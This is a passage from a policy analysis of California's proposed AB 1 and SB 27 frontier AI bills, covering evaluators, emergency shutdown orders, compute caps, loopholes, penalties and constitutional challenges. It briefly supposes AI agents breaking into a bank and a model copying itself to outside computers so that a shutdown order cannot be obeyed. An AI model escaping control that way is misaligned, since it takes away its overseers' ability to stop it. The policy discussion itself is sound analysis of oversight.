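The evaluators could not watch everything, however. The three outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files to analyze, covering less than three weeks. An evaluator would need software to search that many records and would probably depend on the company to collect them properly. An evaluator who works with the same engineers for years may also come to share their view of what is normal, so the state might have to rotate its evaluators.

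Evaluators may also be unable to do much about the problems they find. Bauer-Kahan's summary does not include a risk level at which a developer must hold a model back. If the final law doesn't either, an evaluator could report that a company's only test for biological weapons risk is a 50-question quiz, and the state might have no rule it could use to require a better test.

### Emergency orders and shutdown

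AB 1 would let California's Office of Emergency Services issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. Disclosure orders could be useful even when nothing needs shutting down. Attorney General Rob Bonta has complained that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with public material. Under AB 1, the office could demand specific records during an incident without waiting for a lawsuit.

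The power to contain an incident could include stopping a company from training a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

How well a shutdown order works depends on where the model is running. If a company's AI agents have broken into a bank but the model that directs them runs in the company's own data center, turning off the model stops the agents. If the model has copied itself to computers elsewhere, or if anyone can download its weights, the company may be unable to comply.

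A shutdown order also works only if officials learn about the emergency in time. OpenAI's own security alert came more than five days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and the state did not know about the attack either, so an order could not have stopped it. An order would therefore depend on other parts of AB 1, such as the evaluators and the duty to report.

Shutting down a widely used model could itself cause harm, for example if hospitals relied on it. SB 1047 would have required developers to weigh that risk. The state would face the same problem if it ordered a shutdown, and it would know less than the developer about who was using the model.

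### SB 27: limits on AI research

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, aims instead to slow the development of more capable AI. The most detailed account of the bill is *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors. They support the bill but list many weaknesses.

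SB 27's main limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months. The $1 billion includes spending on computing and staff pay. Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving labs, but he did not name them.

The first limit caps the share of a developer's computing power that may be used for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. Because the cap covers research by both humans and AI, officials would have to decide only what counted as research, not when a model was designing its successor "without human input".

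The second limit is a waiting period. For a set time after a frontier model's weights last changed, the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs and trains frontier models. The developer could still keep training the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work.

Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the waiting period blank. The following numbers are invented.

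Suppose a developer has 1 million chips and uses 600,000 of them for research:

- A cap of 40 percent would cut its research to 400,000 chips, a reduction of one third.
- If the developer later bought another million chips, the cap would allow 0.40 × 2 million = 800,000 chips for research, more than it used before the law.

A cap on the share of computing power therefore slows a company at first but does not stop its research from growing as it buys more chips. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent that growth.

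If each model helps to build the next and takes four months to build, a three-month waiting period would lengthen each cycle to seven months. In 28 months, the developer would complete four cycles instead of seven. The real effect would be smaller, because the developer could use older models for research during the wait.

Lifland and colleagues think the two limits work well together. The cap would have a strong effect immediately, while the waiting period would matter most once AI did nearly all of the research and each new model could quickly produce a better one. They hope SB 27 might provide about an extra year, though they call this quite optimistic. They would want people to use that time for safety research and negotiating national and international limits.

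From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could slow AI progress in other ways and require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing full "speed limits" and even absolute limits on how capable models can be. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

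The bill would also require the largest developers to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on what their models can do, how they divide their computing power, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey suggest that the state would have to specify how companies survey their employees.

### Ways around SB 27

Lifland and colleagues worry most about a loophole for small models. The waiting period covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the cap may also exclude smaller models. Training methods improve so fast that a new model below the threshold can probably outperform a larger one from several months earlier. A developer could therefore do its research with new small models and never have to wait. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising this exemption.

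A large developer could also let others do the research. A startup could use the large developer's newest model for AI research without any waiting period, and the startup's computing power would not count toward the large developer's cap. The large developer might then buy the startup or hire its staff.

The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. A company with several types of chip could choose a method, and divide work among its chips, to make its research share look smaller. It would also have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

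Independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state would rely on the companies' own calculations and have no power to audit them. Chemical plants reported their own pollution on similar terms, and some of the cuts they reported were not real. If AB 1 also passed, its embedded evaluators might check some of the figures sooner.

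The penalties depend on another blank. A court could order a company to comply, and could fine it $1 million or some percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher, for each violation on each day. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue:

- at 0.001 percent, the percentage comes to $500,000, so the $1 million figure would apply;
- at 0.1 percent, the maximum is $50 million a day;
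- at 1 percent, it is $500 million a day, more than three times the company's daily revenue.

The lowest of these penalties might be less than the company would lose by complying. Either of the others would probably make compliance cheaper. SB 53's maximum penalty, by contrast, is $1 million per violation regardless of the company's size.

### Which provisions are standards?

| Provision | Kind of rule | What the state would decide |
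|---|---|---|
| AB 1: report more incidents, within 24 hours or one hour | Disclosure | What counts as an incident |
| AB 1: assess models before internal use and release | Management-based rule | When the developer must assess, though perhaps not how much risk is acceptable |
| AB 1: embedded evaluators | Verification | Who checks the developer |
| AB 1: stronger whistleblower protections | Verification, by employees | Who may safely report a danger |
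| AB 1: emergency orders to disclose information | Disclosure | What the company must reveal about an incident |
| AB 1: emergency orders to contain an incident | Substantive standard, case by case | What the company must do or stop doing |
| SB 27: monthly reports | Disclosure | What the reports must cover |
| SB 27: independent checks of those reports from October 2028 | Verification | That someone else must check the figures |
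| SB 27: cap on computing power for research | Substantive standard | The maximum share |
| SB 27: waiting period | Substantive standard | How long the developer must wait |
| SB 27: minimum computing power for safety, and other limits | Substantive standard, set by an agency | The minimum, and how fast or far capabilities may advance |

AB 1 consists mostly of disclosure and verification, despite its full title, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act. SB 27 contains more standards, but they govern how fast companies advance rather than how safe a particular model must be. A company could obey both of SB 27's main limits and still release a model that helps novices make biological weapons. Judging by their sponsors' and supporters' accounts, neither bill clearly restores SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

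### Where the bills stand

As of 9 December 2026, AB 1 and SB 27 were newly introduced bills, and any part of them could change. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Bonta supports both bills. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1, which improves its chances of passing.

SB 27's April start is ambitious because California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. Without such a vote, the cap would probably begin in 2028 at the earliest, which some supporters would consider too late. Of the bill's reviewers at the AI Futures Project, one forecaster's median estimate for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, and the others' median estimates fall later that year.

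Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to sign any bills that pass. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that both he and Newsom have expressed support for new measures, but that support is not a promise to sign these two bills.

Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the same day. One would impose criminal penalties on developers whose models escape human control. Another would place a moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Mowshowitz identifies the moratorium bill as SB 11. SB 27 looks like a compromise by comparison, although he notes that it too would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier.

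### Does anyone know what standard to write?

The blanks in SB 27 illustrate a long-standing objection to binding standards. If the bill's drafters do not know whether the cap should be 20 or 60 percent, critics can fairly ask how an emergency agency will know. In 2025 the governor's working group described the methods for evaluating models as nascent, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk assessment in October 2026 suggest that the methods are still immature.

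But some useful standards require little new science. OpenAI ran its hacking test with the models' safeguards off and without its main monitoring system. The state could easily require developers to monitor every such test, and an evaluator could easily check compliance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told reporters at the launch of SB 27 that basic safety practices already exist but companies largely do not follow them, because none will risk falling behind.

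If Adler is right, a binding rule could help even if it only required precautions the companies already know about. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, but a rule that also applies to them removes much of that disadvantage. Disclosure would not have the same effect, because a company can disclose that it skipped a precaution and still be first to market.

Release standards are harder to set. A legislature that forbade any model from giving "meaningful help" with a biological weapon would need a test for such help, and the test might be wrong. The European Union begins with a general duty to reduce risk and lets a regulator reject weak justifications. SB 27 instead limits computing power, which officials can measure more easily than danger. But the cap treats all frontier research alike, so an experiment to make a model cheaper to run uses up the allowance just as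 an experiment to make it better at hacking does.

### Can a state agency do this?

SB 27 would require the Office of Emergency Services, a disaster-response agency, to decide every three months how fast the world's leading AI companies may advance. Regulators with narrower tasks have struggled to find staff. The EU's AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety before enforcement began, and New York's new office got its first full-time employee in September. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still uncertain.

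AB 1 includes plans for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could give the state some of the expertise it lacks. The state is well placed to hire because many of the people who understand frontier models live there, but it would have to compete with the companies' salaries. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock warns that an enormous amount of work remains.

Mowshowitz takes this objection seriously. A year earlier, he writes, he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 because he would have been too worried that the state would carry it out poorly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks RSI could be less than a year away. His argument for urgency doesn't show that the agency will be competent, and someone who expects slower progress could accept everything else he says and still prefer to wait.

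The requirement to make findings and consider milder options would offer some protection against arbitrary decisions, but it would also slow the agency down. If officials needed six months to justify a new limit, two quarterly reviews would have passed, and the models that prompted the limit might already be obsolete.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that large companies welcome rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. Mowshowitz replies that AB 1 and SB 27 would meaningfully restrict only frontier labs, putting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

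His reply is strong for SB 27. A company that spends less than $1 billion a year on frontier research would face neither the cap nor the waiting period, and could catch up while its larger competitors waited. The reply is weaker for AB 1, because its threshold is ten times lower. If working with an embedded evaluator cost a company $5 million a year, that would be about 4 percent of the research budget of a company that spends $120 million, and 0.05 percent for one that spends $10 billion. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that AB 1 would extend the state's rules to more companies, and most of those added would be smaller.

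The opposite concern applies to SB 27, which could slow the most closely watched companies and help less careful ones. If developers in China or elsewhere did not slow down, the capped companies' lead would shrink. Supporters can answer that a company with a lead can give up some of it without falling behind, and that a working limit in California would make an international one easier to negotiate. Neither answer is certain, because the first depends on the size of the lead and the second on other governments.

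Some employees of the large developers want the restrictions anyway. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both bills based on what he has heard, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support them. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes AB 1 but has mixed feelings about SB 27, partly because of the cap on the share of computing power. These are personal views, and the companies may take different positions once lobbying begins. OpenAI's call for a stronger SB 53 did not commit it to supporting a limit on its own research.

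### Congress, preemption and the voluntary approach

There is a good case for leaving these rules to Congress. Developers usually release models nationwide, and federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that California lacks. A single set of rules is also cheaper to follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank American Enterprise Institute, groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers can now prepare similar documents for all three states. AB 1 would end some of that uniformity unless New York and Illinois did the same.

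They might follow, since both based much of their laws on SB 53. Ziosi and her coauthors at the Carnegie Endowment argue that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Whether this influence is a reason for California to act or to be cautious depends on how good its standards are. The formula Ziosi and her coauthors use, trusting developers but verifying what they say, fits AB 1's evaluators better than SB 27's limits on research.

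The practical objection to waiting for Congress is that it has not acted. White describes Congress as seemingly unable to compromise on AI safety, and Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for a federal law like SB 27. The most recent federal proposal is an outline, which three House members from both parties announced on 19 November in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

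A federal law could set a minimum and let states go further, or it could preempt stricter state laws. A preemptive law that required only disclosure would leave the country with less regulation than California might adopt on its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot override a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

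SB 27 would be an obvious target for such a lawsuit because it could limit research done in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the in-state sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. Limiting out-of-state research would go further than regulating sales in California, especially if the company never sells the resulting model.

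The Governor of California's announcement describes the federal government's approach for now as voluntary. That may understate federal influence, since Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Both descriptions could be accurate if companies cooperate voluntarily because they fear the consequences of refusing. In that case, the federal government already has some of the control over releases that SB 1047's opponents feared, but without a published standard that a company could meet or a court could review.

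### Free speech

A developer could also challenge these laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. This legal risk is greater for some disclosure rules than for many safety standards.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. The date of an incident and the share of chips a company uses for research seem to fit that description.

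Requiring a company to give its opinion about danger may violate the First Amendment. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by requiring online businesses to assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material. The following month, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a required assessment of catastrophic risk also forces it to give an opinion on a controversial subject.

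California could reply that those cases concerned companies' views about other people's speech, whereas SB 53 and AB 1 concern whether a product can help someone make a nerve agent or break into a power station. Reporting on those risks is closer to a drug company's reporting on side effects. The reply would be weaker if California copied the European duty to assess harmful manipulation, because a court would have to consider which political messages count as harmful.

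Keeping the reports confidential might not solve the First Amendment problem. The assessments in *NetChoice v. Bonta* went only to the state, and the court still treated them as compelled speech.

A rule requiring companies to encrypt model weights or monitor their agents mainly regulates conduct, so it would be easier to defend in court than a disclosure rule. Whether the same is true of SB 27's cap is less clear, since a developer might argue that training a model is a form of expression. If courts struck down the duty to publish risk assessments but upheld the duty to take precautions, a state that had chosen disclosure as the cautious option would have chosen the one more vulnerable to legal challenge.
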